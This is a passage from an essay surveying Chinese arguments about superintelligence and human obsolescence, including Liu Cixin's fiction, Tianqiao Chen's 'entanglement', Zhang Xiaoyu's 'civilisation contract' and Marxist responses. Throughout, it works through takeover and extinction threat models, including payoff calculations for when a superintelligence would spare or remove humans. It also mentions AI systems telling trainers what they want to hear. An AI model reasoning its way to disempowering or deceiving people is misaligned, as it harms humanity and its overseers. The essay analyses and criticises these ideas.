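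Fan Yilun, a scholar who has analysed the story, argues that Liu wavers in it between technological determinism and humanism. Liu, a computer engineer, once programmed an "Electronic Poet", which Delo's *Kitajska bo z znanstveno fantastiko spreminjala prihodnost* calls the first Chinese poetry generator.

### Ants that can go on strike

The weaker party has more bargaining power in the short novel *Of Ants and Dinosaurs*, also published in English as *The Cretaceous Past*. Its dinosaurs have fire, a simple language and a kind of writing, but they are clumsy. They use whole pine trees as candles and write on cave walls with charred trunks. The ants have cities on every continent. Soh explains in *Soh Kam Yung reviewed Of Ants and Dinosaurs by Liu Cixin* that the dinosaurs cannot do tiny work, while the ants are intelligent as a group but too small to change much around them.

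The ants and dinosaurs begin cooperating because of a dinosaur's bad teeth. The dinosaurs get dentists, surgeons and precision workers, while the ants get food and, later, ideas, since the dinosaurs are more imaginative. LibraryThing's *Of Ants and Dinosaurs* lists writing, mathematics, computers, nuclear fusion and space travel among the results. When the ants go on strike, they almost shut down the dinosaurs' industries, according to *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews Of Ants and Dinosaurs by Cixin Liu* (Wolfe, 2020).

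The strike works because the dinosaurs cannot do delicate work such as repairing watches, and only the ants can do it for them. Each species is bad at something the other does well. A superintelligence would not depend on humans in this way if it could build small robots whenever it needed delicate work. Economists use the theory of comparative advantage to answer the separate question of whether it might still gain from trading with people who were worse than it at everything.

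The ants and dinosaurs in the novel come into conflict even though they need each other. The dinosaurs ignore the ants' warnings that industry is destroying the environment, and the ants conclude that they must destroy the dinosaurs or die alongside them. The attempt brings down both civilisations. The ants can attempt it because the dinosaurs have let them into every machine that needs fine work. A superintelligence that relied on human technicians would have a reason to keep them, but the danger posed by their access would also give it a reason to replace them as soon as it could.

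It is not obvious which species stands for humans. In *Ants and dinosaurs as metaphor for China and US*, Kidd reads the pair as two countries that depend on each other and are heading for conflict. Mi Lei has compared AI to ants, which are stupid individually but much more intelligent in large numbers. If AI is the ants, humans are the dinosaurs, large and imaginative creatures that hand the ants one delicate job after another until they cannot run a factory alone. The danger then comes from human dependence on AI, and it can grow while humans are still stronger.

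### Bugs that nobody has beaten

*Science Fiction World* serialised *The Three-Body Problem* from May to December 2006, according to the entry *Liu Cixin* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. In the novel, aliens from a planet with three suns have launched a fleet to take over the Earth, and it will arrive in a little over four centuries. They send humanity a short message calling people bugs. Two scientists despair and get drunk. A policeman named Shi Qiang drives them to a field full of locusts and asks whether the aliens are further ahead of humans than humans are of locusts. He points out that people have attacked locusts with poison, fire and natural enemies and have never beaten them.

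The scientists cheer up, but people probably did drive one species of locust to extinction. In the 1870s the Rocky Mountain locust formed some of the largest swarms ever recorded, over the western United States and Canada, and it survived people's attempts to kill it. The last known living specimens date from 1902. Entomologists suspect that settlers wiped it out unintentionally by ploughing and grazing the river valleys where it laid its eggs.

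Locusts survive because exterminating them would be too expensive. They breed fast and scatter over enormous areas, and governments have other things to spend money on. Humans breed slowly and live mostly in cities that depend on power, water and food deliveries. A superintelligence would also be better at exterminating humans than governments are at exterminating locusts. Shi Qiang's argument shows that a large gap in intelligence does not guarantee extermination, but to conclude that humans would survive, he also needs the claim that they would be as hard to exterminate as locusts.

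Even if that claim were true, it would address only the fear of extinction. People have no use or regard for pests. Pests live on what people fail to guard, and people kill them in huge numbers without wiping out the species. People who worry about becoming useless would hardly be reassured that some of their descendants might survive this way.

The aliens treat humans as a potential threat rather than as bugs, which cannot invent technology. They send proton-sized computers to sabotage physics experiments on Earth because they fear that human science will overtake theirs before their fleet arrives. A superintelligence that expected humans to build a rival machine could have the same reason to act against them, even if they were useless as workers.

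### Liu on AI and human obsolescence

The bleakness of *The Three-Body Problem* and its sequels is a poor guide to Liu's opinions. China Review News Agency's *人民日報對話劉慈欣* (2026) ("People's Daily in Conversation with Liu Cixin") reports that he told a People's Daily reporter that year that he used the dark ideas to attract readers, who now take them for real laws of cosmic society. He said he feels as if he had lit a fire that he cannot control. In an earlier interview with China Daily, he said that the dark forest applies to beings on different stars, who cannot talk things over, and that even there it is only one of many possibilities. It does not obviously apply to an AI that people build on Earth and talk to every day.

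Liu's remarks on AI have become more serious. In May 2023 he said that ChatGPT's influence would not lead to machines ruling humans as they do in science fiction, as Qu reported in the South China Morning Post. In April 2024 he told Global Times that AI would replace human work in many fields in the short term and might surpass human intelligence in the long term. A year later he thought AI might replace writers in 10 to 20 years, according to Global Times' *AI possibly replacing writers in 10-20 years* (2025).

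At the panel in March 2026, Mi Lei asked Liu whether AI would make humans obsolete. Liu described a gradual handover that begins with repetitive, unimportant work and ends with most decisions and the running of society. He called it a road of no return. He said the AI might well give the power back if people asked for it, but by then they might not want it and would no longer know how to use it. In this account, humans lose their place through a long series of sensible decisions to delegate, much as his dinosaurs did. This could happen without a rebellion, and the AI would not need to be a superintelligence or have any view of people's worth.

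Liu expected that society would have to give up the principle that those who do not work shall not eat. He could imagine unrest like that of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machinery in the early nineteenth century, or a successful reform, after which technology would keep most people in comfort. He found it hard to say which was more dangerous, because nobody knows what such comfort would do to the human spirit.

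He has given two different answers on whether people could keep up by merging with machines. At the panel he said the idea might be a way for humans to console themselves. He compared AI to a fast train that will pass people in an instant without stopping, and said that adding a small human part to it would make little difference. In the People's Daily interview later that year he was more hopeful. He said that the usual picture of a sudden takeover might be too simple and that humans still had options, and he expected people and AI to fuse more and more. "If we cannot beat it, we can join it," he said, according to Global Times' *AI points to the future of Earth's civilization*. The train comparison is harder to answer, because a person who joined a superintelligence would be useful to it only if the human part did something that the rest could not do with fewer resources.

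Liu sees human obsolescence as only partly a loss. Chen's *Intelligenza Artificiale ed esplorazione spaziale* quotes him, in Italian, as feeling "a strong affection" for AI. He argues that evolution fitted humans to survive in the wild on one planet, and that with their present abilities they will never spread into the universe. AI might do so, and might thereby fulfil humanity's highest aspirations. He says this future would still have meaning even though it may not belong to humans.

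Kenh14's *Lưu Từ Hân cảnh báo tương lai nền văn minh Trái Đất*, a Vietnamese report on the interview, adds that in March Liu likened humanity to the small program that starts a computer, loads the operating system and then withdraws. This claim needs some caution because the comparison does not appear in the published transcript of that month's panel. It does fit his argument, since a computer cannot start without this program but has no use for it once the operating system is running.

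Liu's consolation depends on what the machine does. If it explored the galaxy out of curiosity and cared about what it found, a person might see it the way parents see children who outlive them. Harari's pi-calculating machine would also come from Earth's civilisation and would spread much further than humans ever could, but it would carry on nothing that people had hoped for.

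## Two Chinese arguments of 2025: Tianqiao Chen on redundancy and Zhang Xiaoyu on a contract

Tianqiao Chen, the founder of the Chinese company Shanda Group, also wants a superintelligence to carry on what people hoped for, but he thinks it will do so only if people build their hopes into it. He argues this in *Ontological Entanglement in the Silicon Age*, a December 2025 essay on Tanka's website. Chen calls the coming machine "God", meaning an intelligence that exceeds all of humanity and is all-knowing and all-powerful by comparison.

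He is writing against people who would be glad to retire. If God does everything better, they reason, humans can step back, let the machine provide for them and live as "happy pets in God's zoo". Chen calls this temptation "The Great Withdrawal". His reply takes one paragraph, which breaks down as follows:

1. People who withdrew would depend on the machine as pets depend on an owner.
2. An owner keeps pets only because the owner has emotional needs.
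3. The machine pursues "extreme entropy reduction and optimization" and has no such needs.
4. People who have withdrawn no longer create any value.
5. An optimiser treats whatever creates no value as "System Redundancy", a fault to correct.
6. The machine would therefore erase people, much as someone wipes a disk.

Chen leaves the second half of the third step unstated. The argument depends most on the fifth step. Introducing the essay in *Humanity Must Entangle With Superintelligence to Survive, Argues Tianqiao Chen*, Zhang Xinyue (2025) turns this step into a general law that superintelligence preserves only what contributes value. Chen's wording is narrower, since he is talking about a machine that would have to provide for people who give nothing back.

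### Spare parts and entropy

Engineers keep some redundant parts on purpose. An airliner has more hydraulic systems than it needs on a normal flight, and a careful company stores second copies of its files. An optimiser that is unsure about the future has reason to keep spares as long as they take few resources to maintain. This does not make humans useful to a superintelligence, which could build better spares, but it shows that being redundant is not in itself a reason to be removed. To argue from redundancy to removal, Chen needs a premise about the upkeep humans require or the threat they pose.

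He comes closest to one with the word "provide". Feeding, housing and entertaining billions of people takes energy and land, and a machine with no regard for them would prefer to use both for something else. That premise is reasonable, but it supports less than Chen concludes, because a machine that stopped providing for people could leave them to farm for themselves. It would have a reason to erase them only if it wanted their land or energy, or feared what they might do.

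Chen's point about entropy doesn't fill the gap. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder, and Chen warns that a pure optimiser might conclude that removing humans would lower it. But removing humans would barely change the planet's output of entropy. The Earth absorbs some 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight and turns almost all of it into heat, whether or not anyone lives there. Eight billion human bodies, at about 100 watts each, give off about 0.8 trillion watts, or roughly seven millionths of that amount. All the energy people use in homes, transport and industry comes to less than 0.02 per cent of it.

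Chen may mean entropy as a metaphor for waste or untidiness. If so, he would have to explain why a superintelligence would want a tidy world. Developers train language models to reduce a quantity called cross-entropy, but this measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Getting better at prediction would not give a model a reason to tidy anything outside the text.

The claim about pets confuses emotion with regard. A machine could lack feelings and still have human welfare among its goals, just as Harari's machine calculates pi without feeling any desire for the answer. Chen needs the stronger claim that the machine doesn't value people for their own sake. That may be true of a particular machine, but it doesn't follow from a lack of emotional needs. His own remedy relies on this distinction, because he proposes to make a machine protect people without making it feel anything.

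### Why Chen would neither stop the machine nor fight it

Chen considers two other ways out before offering his own. One is to stop development, which he thinks nobody can do because countries and companies are caught in a "global Prisoner's Dilemma" in which whoever hesitates hands godlike power to somebody else.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two countries can each build a superintelligence or wait. If both wait, each gets a payoff of 3. If one builds alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both build, each gets 1. Building is better for a country whether its rival waits (5 rather than 3) or builds (1 rather than 0). Both therefore build and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited.

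These payoffs assume that the winner gets something worth having. Chen also holds that humans cannot control the machine, and if he is right, neither country would gain power by building it. Suppose that any superintelligence, whoever builds it, leaves both countries with 0. Each country then gets 3 if both wait and 0 in every other case, so neither can gain by building. The dilemma returns only if builders can control the machine, or can at least shape it in their favour, or wrongly believe that they can.

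Governments and companies could easily keep racing because of a mistaken belief about what they would win, but they can change their minds, so "no brakes" is a claim about politics. Chen's statement that stopping would violate the laws of physics is wrong if he means it literally, because no physical law requires anyone to build a data centre. By the time Zeng Yi gave his interview in February 2026, some scientists, including AI pioneers, had backed an open letter calling for a temporary "prohibition" on superintelligence, as China Daily noted. The letter can't stop development by itself, but it shows that some of the people who understand the technology best reject the view that everyone must go on.

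Chen's objection to fighting is more persuasive. He argues that if people appoint themselves God's "external regulator" or enemy, they force the machine to treat them as an obstacle. Even a machine that wanted nothing people own might disarm people who could switch it off.

But Chen considers only the threat that resistance poses, and people who gave up every means of resisting would also be easier to remove. He also describes regulation as if it could begin only once a superintelligence was awake. Developers already supervise much weaker systems, and they can correct or delete a model that cannot resist. Chen's remedy depends on this power, because someone has to choose what the machine will remember and what it will avoid. The "entanglement" he offers as an alternative to control is therefore a form of control, exercised early through training.

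### Human history as the machine's own memory

Chen uses "entanglement" to mean a fusion in which human will becomes part of the machine, as genes are part of a body. He follows the philosopher John Locke, who based personal identity on the continuity of consciousness, and describes memory as the container of a self and decision as its expression. A library has no self, on this view, because it has memory but makes no choices. When an AI's memories constrain its decisions and those decisions become new memories, Chen expects the loop to strengthen itself and give the system a stable character. He calls this "functional awareness" and says it is not consciousness.

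He then asks whose memories should fill the container. Developers now give AI human history as information about somebody else, and Chen thinks a bystander cannot feel compassion. He wants the machine to take history as its autobiography. It should recall trembling in Auschwitz rather than learn that people suffered in the Second World War. Its "I" would be all of humanity, so it would read a victim's diary as a record of its own pain and a perpetrator's papers as a record of a sickness it once had.

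Chen says that engineers would have to "deceive" the self-attention mechanism of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Self-attention calculates how much each piece of a text bears on the others. "Self" means only that the text is compared with itself, and the mechanism contains no belief about who the reader is. Language models have already trained on huge numbers of first-person diaries, memoirs and letters. This taught them to write in a diarist's voice, which is very different from believing that the diarist's life is their own. Rewriting more of history with "I" in place of "they" might only make them more fluent at writing diaries.

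A superintelligence could also work out where its memories came from. George IV is said to have told people that he fought at Waterloo, although he was in England at the time, and believing it would not have made it true. A machine that knows how engineers build machines could check its own memories even more easily. But the memories could still affect the machine after it discovered their origin, just as parents can learn that natural selection gave them their love for their children and go on loving them. Chen could therefore drop the deception if engineers found another way to make the machine care about what its memories contain.

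Memory of suffering does not reliably produce compassion either. Some survivors of cruelty devote their lives to preventing it, and others want revenge. Nations have started wars over injuries that nobody alive had suffered. A machine that remembered every wrong in history as its own would have many grievances, and it might blame the descendants of those who committed them.

The method raises a deeper difficulty if it works, because a machine that took itself to be the whole of humanity might decide that humanity was safe as long as the machine was. It would then have no more need of living people than Liu's collector god had of living poets once he had copied their work. Chen seems ready to accept this. He writes that "we are here to extend human will further", not to make human life longer. In his epilogue he says it would not matter if human bodies could not survive in space or if people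 chose a digital existence. By this standard, entanglement could succeed even after the last person had died, and readers who came to the essay worried about being wiped like a disk may feel that he has not addressed their worry.

### Making suffering expensive

A camp guard's memoir may contain satisfaction as well as cruelty, and a machine that remembered both the guard's life and the victim's might learn from either. Chen's second proposal is to fix how much each counts by having developers build "functional pain" into the reward models that score an AI in training. A victim's suffering would carry an enormous negative weight and have an "absolute veto", while a sadist's pleasure would carry no positive weight. The machine would not feel pain, but it would avoid causing suffering because doing so would sharply lower its scores.

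A machine that simply added up pleasure and pain could approve of torture if enough people enjoyed watching it. Chen's asymmetric weights rule that out, but they are less effective at protecting people's lives.

A machine might score an outcome as the good it achieves minus 1,000 times the suffering. Another century of human life might bring 100 units of good and 5 of suffering, for a score of 100 − 5,000 = −4,900. If the machine killed everyone painlessly in their sleep, it would achieve nothing and cause no suffering, for a score of 0. It would therefore choose the killing, and raising the multiplier to a million would widen the gap between the scores. Chen fears that an optimiser without his weights would remove humans because it could not calculate what is lost when a person dies. An optimiser that counted only suffering would miss that loss too.

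He could repair this by also penalising death, or by giving happy lives a positive value. He does list love and sacrifice beside pain among the vulnerabilities that should carry negative weights. He presumably means harm to people who love, since a machine penalised for love itself would try to prevent it. Each repair moves him further from a single alarm for pain and closer to a full account of what makes a human life go well. Giving machines good goals is so hard because it requires such an account.

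An absolute veto would also forbid too much. It would rule out surgery, because surgeons hurt patients to cure them. If a hospital has one ventilator and two dying patients, either choice leaves a victim, so the veto would forbid both and give no help in deciding between them. Somebody would also have to tell the machine who the victims were. In many wars, soldiers on both sides wrote home that they were the victims, and for some of them this stopped being true from one year to the next.

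Chen compares the effect of his penalties to post-traumatic stress disorder, which is an unfortunate model because people with the disorder often avoid whatever reminds them of the trauma. If a machine lost points whenever it read about victims, as Chen literally describes, the easiest way to keep its score up would be to stop reading about them. Developers would need to penalise the suffering itself, including suffering the machine had not looked for, and this is much harder to measure.

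Some of these faults may come from the drafting, and a short manifesto is not a technical design. But both of Chen's proposals try to create regard for people in the machine, and neither gives people any work that the machine could not do for itself. He does say that humans must stay in order to "teach God to bleed", but that job would end once the machine had learned the lesson. He thus concedes that people cannot be made useful again. He also implicitly concedes that his fifth step is false as a general law, because if entanglement works, a superintelligence will protect people who contribute nothing to it. Uselessness would then be fatal only to people for whom the machine had no regard.

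### Zhang Xiaoyu on prehistoric animals and cheap intelligence

Zhang Xiaoyu, a historian of technology, is looking for something that could restrain a superior intelligence even if people failed to give it the right feelings. In interviews and in his 2025 book on the prehistory of AI civilisation, he says that humans are like prehistoric animals compared with AI. The comparison is about time as well as ability, because he thinks everything people have done so far may turn out to be the beginning of AI's history.

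Prehistoric animals met very different fates after humans arrived. Settlers from Polynesia reached New Zealand around 1300 and hunted the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, to extinction within about two centuries. The aurochs, a large wild ox, survived in Europe until the last known one died in Poland in 1627, but its descendants, domestic cattle, now number more than a billion. Like the general argument from the treatment of animals, the comparison does not show what the stronger party would decide. It also fails at one important point, because humans would have made the superintelligence, whereas these animals had no part in making humans.

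Zhang argues that once companies can manufacture intelligence, it becomes a cheap industrial good, and people who live by mental work have to compete with it on price. He calls the amount of machine intelligence that matches one person's work a "human equivalent" (人类当量), modeled on the way engineers rate bombs in tons of TNT.

Suppose a translator charges 200 dollars for a day's work and a machine produces something equally good for 2 dollars. The translator could match the machine's price only by working for 25 cents an hour, which would not pay for food in most cities. She is as skilled as before, and people still want what she produces, but they can get it elsewhere for less than it costs to keep her alive. This account of redundancy is more exact than Chen's because it specifies what a person has to compete with. However, it covers only work that a machine can match, and because it is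 based on output, it leaves out whatever customers value about dealing with a person.

Like Harari's useless class, the translator has become useless to an economy that humans may still run, and not yet to a superintelligence.

### A child or an alien

Zhang takes up Liu's idea of the dark forest, in which civilisations on distant stars cannot learn each other's intentions and so have reason to strike first. But he rejects the view of AI as a hostile alien civilisation. AI has learned from human language and records, whereas an alien civilisation would have its own history. Zhang describes AI as a child that people have educated.

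He is right that this removes some of the causes of conflict in the dark forest. Developers can talk to an AI system, run it thousands of times and watch what it does, but none of this makes its intentions plain. A system that learned to please its trainers may say what they want to hear, and a shared language makes this easier. Humans and AI systems may therefore still have good reason to distrust each other.

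The comparison with a child also assumes that the parents set a good example. Tang Shiqi (2026), the dean of Peking University's School of International Studies, agrees in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* ("Answering the Questions of the Age of AI") that AI gets its intelligence from human civilisation, and he calls it a mirror image of human intelligence. But people still control, deceive, rob, hate and make war on one another, and he thinks these relations will inevitably show up in the thinking of AI, which may take human ideas further than people have. He expects people's relations with AI to be complicated and dangerous until people treat one another humanely.

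Tang does not mention Zhang, but his argument is a good test of Zhang's optimism. Human children also have social instincts that their parents did not have to teach, and they spend years too weak to do much harm. An AI has no such instincts unless training produces them, and it could be weak for only a short time.

### The civilisation contract

Zhang's "civilisation contract" (文明契约) has to work even if the child turns out badly. Philosophers have long doubted that the strong can have contracts with the weak, because those who can neither help nor hurt the strong have nothing to bargain with. In 1751 David Hume imagined creatures who lived among humans and could reason, but were too weak in body and mind to resist or to make anyone feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require people to treat them gently, but that justice would place no restraint on people.

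Other Chinese scholars have turned to contracts. Researchers at Fudan University released a report in April 2026 that offers an intelligent-contract ethics as a bridge between superintelligence and future humanity, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Fudan Think Tank Report Intelligent-Contract Ethics* (2026). Yang Qingfeng, who had already hoped for an agreement under which humans and machines do each other no harm, led a second Fudan report two months later, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026). Hume's objection applies to an agreement between two parties once one of them neither needs nor fears the other.

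A contract that runs through time could get around the objection, because a third party that does not exist yet would supply the power that humans lack. Zhang's idea is strongest when reconstructed in this way. An intelligence that surpasses humans has reason to expect that something will surpass it in turn, and it would want its successor to spare it. If successors judge earlier intelligences by how they treated those who were weaker, sparing humans is in its interest. Each successor will face the same choice, because it too has reason to expect a successor.

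Pensions work in a similar way. Workers pay for the retired, who can no longer do anything for them, and expect the next generation of workers to pay for them in turn.

The condition for keeping such a contract is simple enough to write down. A superintelligence that would otherwise remove humans will spare them if

p × q × L > G

G is what the machine would gain by removing humans, minus the resources this would take and the value of any use or regard it has for them. L is what the machine would lose, by its own goals, if a successor removed it. p is the chance that a stronger intelligence it cannot control will arrive, and q is how much its treatment of humans improves its chance of being spared. If G is 1, L is 1,000, p is 10 per cent and q is 5 per cent, the left side is 5, which is more than G, so the machine keeps the contract. If p falls to 1 per cent, the left side falls to 0.5 and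 humans lose their protection.

If a machine is certain it will have no successor, p is zero and the contract gives it no reason to spare anyone. If everybody knows that the fourth intelligence will be the last, the contract also fails for the earlier ones. The fourth need not care how the third behaved, and the third can foresee this, so it has nothing to gain by sparing the second. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the machine that decides about humans. But as long as no intelligence knows that it is the last, each has some reason to behave well. When the stakes are high and sparing humans takes few resources, even a small chance of a successor may be enough.

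A more serious problem is that a superintelligence might well design its own successor. If it can pass its goals on to the new machine, it need not fear judgement and may not mind being replaced. The pi-calculating machine, for example, would lose nothing by its own standards if a faster one scrapped it for parts and went on calculating. A superintelligence that cannot be sure of passing on its goals has a strong reason not to build a successor and to stop anyone else from building one. The contract therefore binds only a machine that can neither control the next intelligence nor prevent it from being built.

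Such a machine is most likely to exist where many developers compete and none can shut down the rest, so the race that Chen deplores would in that respect help Zhang's contract. But humans might also build the successor, so the expectation of one, which gives the contract its force, also makes humans more of a threat. A superintelligence that feared being surpassed could protect itself by treating humans well, in case a successor judged it, or by making sure that they never built anything again.

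Even an uncontrollable successor might judge its predecessors by another rule. It could reward those that helped it come into existence sooner, or ignore their past and consider only the resources needed to keep them. Zhang's rule has an advantage if every intelligence in the line has read the same human books and finds it the obvious rule to expect. People could improve its chances by writing about it, since AI systems learn from what people write. A machine with very different goals might still not find it obvious.

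Humans, the first intelligence in the line, would also be judged badly under the rule, because they hunted the moa to extinction and keep animals in factory farms. They could argue that until recently they had no reason to expect a successor. That excuse is getting weaker, so anyone who believes in the contract has a selfish reason to treat animals better now. Zeng asks people to do something similar for other reasons.

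If the contract held, humans would have an instrumental value independent of their labour, as living evidence of the machine's good behaviour. How many humans the machine needed, and in what condition, would depend on what it expected its successor to accept, which might be only a few thousand people living on a well-kept island.

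## Chinese arguments that humans would keep a use or do not need one

Several Chinese writers think humanity need not depend on a machine's calculation for its survival, as the people on that island would. Some argue that the economy, rather than the machine, makes people useless, or that people can decide to keep some work for themselves. Others expect humans to change, to share the world with machines or to stop minding that they are no longer special.

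### Who owns the machines

Liu Haijun (2021), a professor of Marxism at Tianjin Normal University, argues in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* ("The Civilising Role of Artificial Intelligence and the Paradoxes of Its Development") that people without work suffer because they have no income, not because having no work is itself a problem. Automation also shuts them out of production, which he says creates the false appearance that they have lost all use.

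Under private ownership, a worker can earn a living only if her labour makes a profit for whoever owns the machines. When a machine does the job more cheaply, she loses her wage, and with it her claim on what the machine produces. Marx compared such workers to paper money withdrawn from circulation. Employers even benefit from unemployment, because unemployed people hold down wages and are available when business picks up. Liu Haijun therefore sees Harari's useless class as the continuation of a process that began with the first factories.

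Suppose that 100 people in a workshop each work eight hours a day, and new machines halve the labour needed. A private owner can keep 50 workers and dismiss the rest. If the workers own the workshop, all 100 can stay and work four hours each for the same output. If machines later do everything, the private owner needs no workers, while the worker-owners still receive what the workshop produces and have the whole day free. In this example, ownership determines whether a useless class appears, since the machines and the people's skills are the same in both cases.

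Liu Haijun adopts the idea in Marx's notebooks that free time will replace labour time as the measure of wealth. By that measure, a person no employer needs could be rich. He also expects private ownership to lose its basis, because it grew out of the scarcity of slaves, land and machinery, whereas any number of people can use the same scientific knowledge. That is true of knowledge, but AI also runs on chips and electricity, which are scarce and easy to withhold from others.

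Yuan (2021), in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, similarly argues that whether AI serves people or endangers them depends on the mode of production, the way a society organises work and ownership. Yuan cites Zhao Tingyang among those who fear that AI could end human history, and thinks such fears assume that AI is a kind of human being with greater powers. In his view only humans engage in "practice", which means changing the world on purpose, creating new things and knowing what they are doing. Marx wrote that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because the architect first builds the house in his head. A machine has no such plan and no needs of its own, such as hunger.

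Yuan concludes that AI is only "machine 2.0" and cannot rule anyone. He attributes its dangers to capitalist use, in which owners dismiss workers, a rich minority upgrades its own bodies and genes, and rival states build intelligent weapons that could destroy humanity. He thinks the remaining risks would be controllable under socialism and would not threaten human survival.

His own example of a machine without practice is AlphaGo, which did not know that it was playing Go but still beat Lee Sedol. In the second game it played a move that professional commentators first took for a mistake, so a program that only follows its algorithm can still find something its makers did not foresee. Liu Haijun argues that robots, however intelligent, have no interests of their own and so cannot come into conflict with people. But Harari's pi-calculating machine would compete with people for electricity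 even though it has no interests in Liu's sense.

Common ownership determines who receives a machine's output only while people control the machine. A superintelligence that had escaped their control would have no reason to care who used to own it. Common ownership also doesn't guarantee that people will keep control, just as Soviet state ownership didn't prevent the Chernobyl reactor from exploding in 1986.

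A Marxist can reply that the pursuit of profit makes people careless, which is a good reason to worry about who builds AI. Liu Haijun writes that when capital uses AI for profit, the probability of losing control approaches infinity, by which he clearly means that disaster becomes nearly certain. He describes AI as a demon that its summoners can no longer command. He thereby concedes that a machine could act against everybody's wishes, including its owners', which is hard to reconcile with his claim that machines threaten people only as the tools of other people.

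### Cook Ding and the smart knife

Wang and Zhang (2026), two philosophers from Dalian University of Technology, ask in *The “Possibility” and “Oughtness” of AI Development* which work people should refuse to hand over even when a machine could do it. They begin with Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The Chinese title of his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings* means roughly "people have their own uses", and Wang and Zhang want AI policy to keep this true.

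They doubt that people would be best off if society supplied everything and nobody worked, because work keeps people healthy, passes on culture and keeps people able to run their own affairs. If a fully automated system began to damage society or nature, people might no longer know how to fix it, much as Liu Cixin feared. People therefore have a reason to stay useful that doesn't depend on pride in their work.

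Their main example comes from the *Zhuangzi*, the Daoist classic. Cook Ding carves an ox so skilfully that his blade slips between the joints. He says he loves the Way, which goes beyond skill. Wang and Zhang imagine a "smart knife" that detects every bone and sinew and cuts faster and more cleanly than he does. If only the carved ox matters, the knife should replace him.

They then consider the wider consequences. The knife would be expensive to build and repair. Keeping it in use would require a central slaughterhouse that brings in cattle from far away and sends the meat back out. Ding would lose work that is good for his body and spirit. They distinguish a "small Way", which covers only the worker, the tool and the material, from a "great Way" that also includes society, nature, morality and health. They argue that a decision to automate should satisfy the great Way.

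In practice this means looking for losses that are hard to reverse. Wang and Zhang worry that people who let machines see, judge and socialise for them will gradually lose those abilities. A doctor may use AI in a diagnosis, but should still judge the illness as a whole and keep the ability to talk to the patient. A care robot should not reduce an old person's contact with others or let the children avoid their duties. By this standard a family could let the robot lift an old parent out of bed but should keep visiting.

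Some skills also survive only if each generation practises them. Wang and Zhang borrow an example from the American philosopher of technology Carl Mitcham, in which a child learning calligraphy with a brush feels as if he is holding his ancestors' hands. A brush that wrote by itself would produce beautiful characters, but the child would learn nothing from it.

Engineers, managers and officials tend to look at a project's benefits, while humanities scholars and the public look at its morality but often miss which part of the technology causes the problem. Wang and Zhang therefore want engineers and ethicists to assess each line of development together in advance, and to stop some. Regulators would then review risky projects and control how quickly machines take over human abilities. Society would revisit these decisions periodically, since many effects appear only after years.

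Some of their reasons may not last. If smart knives became cheap and small enough for every village, the objections about price and transport would disappear, and Ding could carve oxen as a hobby, as people still ride horses. The criteria also depend heavily on the taste of whoever applies them. Wang and Zhang ask whether a farmer who only presses a button would need to go to the gym, but someone who has spent forty years bent over rice seedlings might prefer that.

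They also believe that machines can never take over everything. They liken AI to the left half of the brain and to slow, deliberate thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "System 2". Intuition and imagination, which they associate with the right half and with fast "System 1" thinking, would remain human. This seems to put AI on the wrong side, because a neural network identifies a face or a promising Go move by rapid pattern recognition, which is closer to intuition than to step-by-step reasoning. If so, human work would need protection because people value it, whether or not a machine could do it.

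Such protection works only while people are in charge. Ding's work matters to him and his customers, but that would give a superintelligence outside their control no reason to keep him or them. The proposal is more useful before such a machine exists, because people who can still run a farm or a hospital without AI can switch it off and still have food and medical care.

### Humans who evolve with their tools

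Han would think it a mistake to try to preserve present human abilities. He imagines the first *Homo sapiens* debating cooked food, houses and clothes with the arguments people now use against gene editing and AI. Some object that cooking would change their bodies and make some of them much cleverer than others, that houses would destroy their way of life, and that clothes would give the wearers powers beyond their nature, such as surviving in the cold. If the objectors had won, nobody today would be able to discuss the matter.

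In his account, people have always competed with their tools as well as used them, and this competition has pushed people to develop. An autonomous AI would be a stronger competitor, but this time people would know that they were evolving and could direct the process with gene editing, implants and links between brains and computers. He warns that a human nature unable to change would head for elimination.

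Han also argues that the pessimists contradict themselves by imagining an ever weaker human mind building ever stronger machines. If humans stopped developing, he argues, AI would stay at its present level too. But engineers can improve a machine without improving themselves to the same degree, just as people can build a crane without growing stronger arms. A machine that designs its own successor may not need engineers at all. Competition can also kill the slower party before it adapts, as happened to the moa.

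Implants could change people faster than inheritance does, but Liu Cixin's doubt about boarding the fast train also applies to them, because the human part would have to add something. Han acknowledges that if people could store and exchange memories, one body might have several identities or several bodies might share one. It would then be unclear which of today's people, if any, had kept up with the machines. He also expects the technology to be expensive and wants everyone to have access to it, since otherwise it would make the strong stronger.

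### A society of several intelligences

Han doubts that one superintelligence would ever stand alone, because artificial agents would have to cooperate to meet their needs, as people do. Wang and Ma (2023), in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, hope that such cooperation could include humans. Their argument has these steps:

1. A superintelligence is possible in principle, and people should prepare for one.
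2. A society can contain either one kind of high intelligence or several.
3. Where there is room for only one, each new kind destroys and replaces the last. The contest is zero-sum, meaning that one side gains exactly what the other loses.
4. Humans would have no advantage over a superintelligence in such a contest.
5. Where there are several, they can play a positive-sum game, in which all of them gain by living together.
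6. Humans should therefore move to the second kind of society, by giving up the demand that AI only obey, recognising its moral status and instilling compassion in it early.

The abstract promises help from evolutionary theory and game theory at the fifth step, but Wang and Ma supply no payoffs. The standard case for cooperation repeats the two countries' prisoner's dilemma over many rounds, with the same payoffs: 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting and 5 for defecting alone. Suppose there is a chance δ of another round each time, and each side cooperates until the other defects, then never again. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

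3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

which holds when δ is at least one half. The left side is 3 in every round. The right side is 5 once, followed by 1 in every later round. Strategies of this kind can also spread by evolution, since those who follow them do well when they meet one another.

The calculation assumes that the injured party survives and can stop cooperating. A superintelligence that removed humans would get 5 once and then whatever it could get alone. If that were 3 or more a round, removing humans would always be better for it than cooperating, however many rounds followed. By this calculation, humans could safely cooperate with a superintelligence only if it did worse without them.

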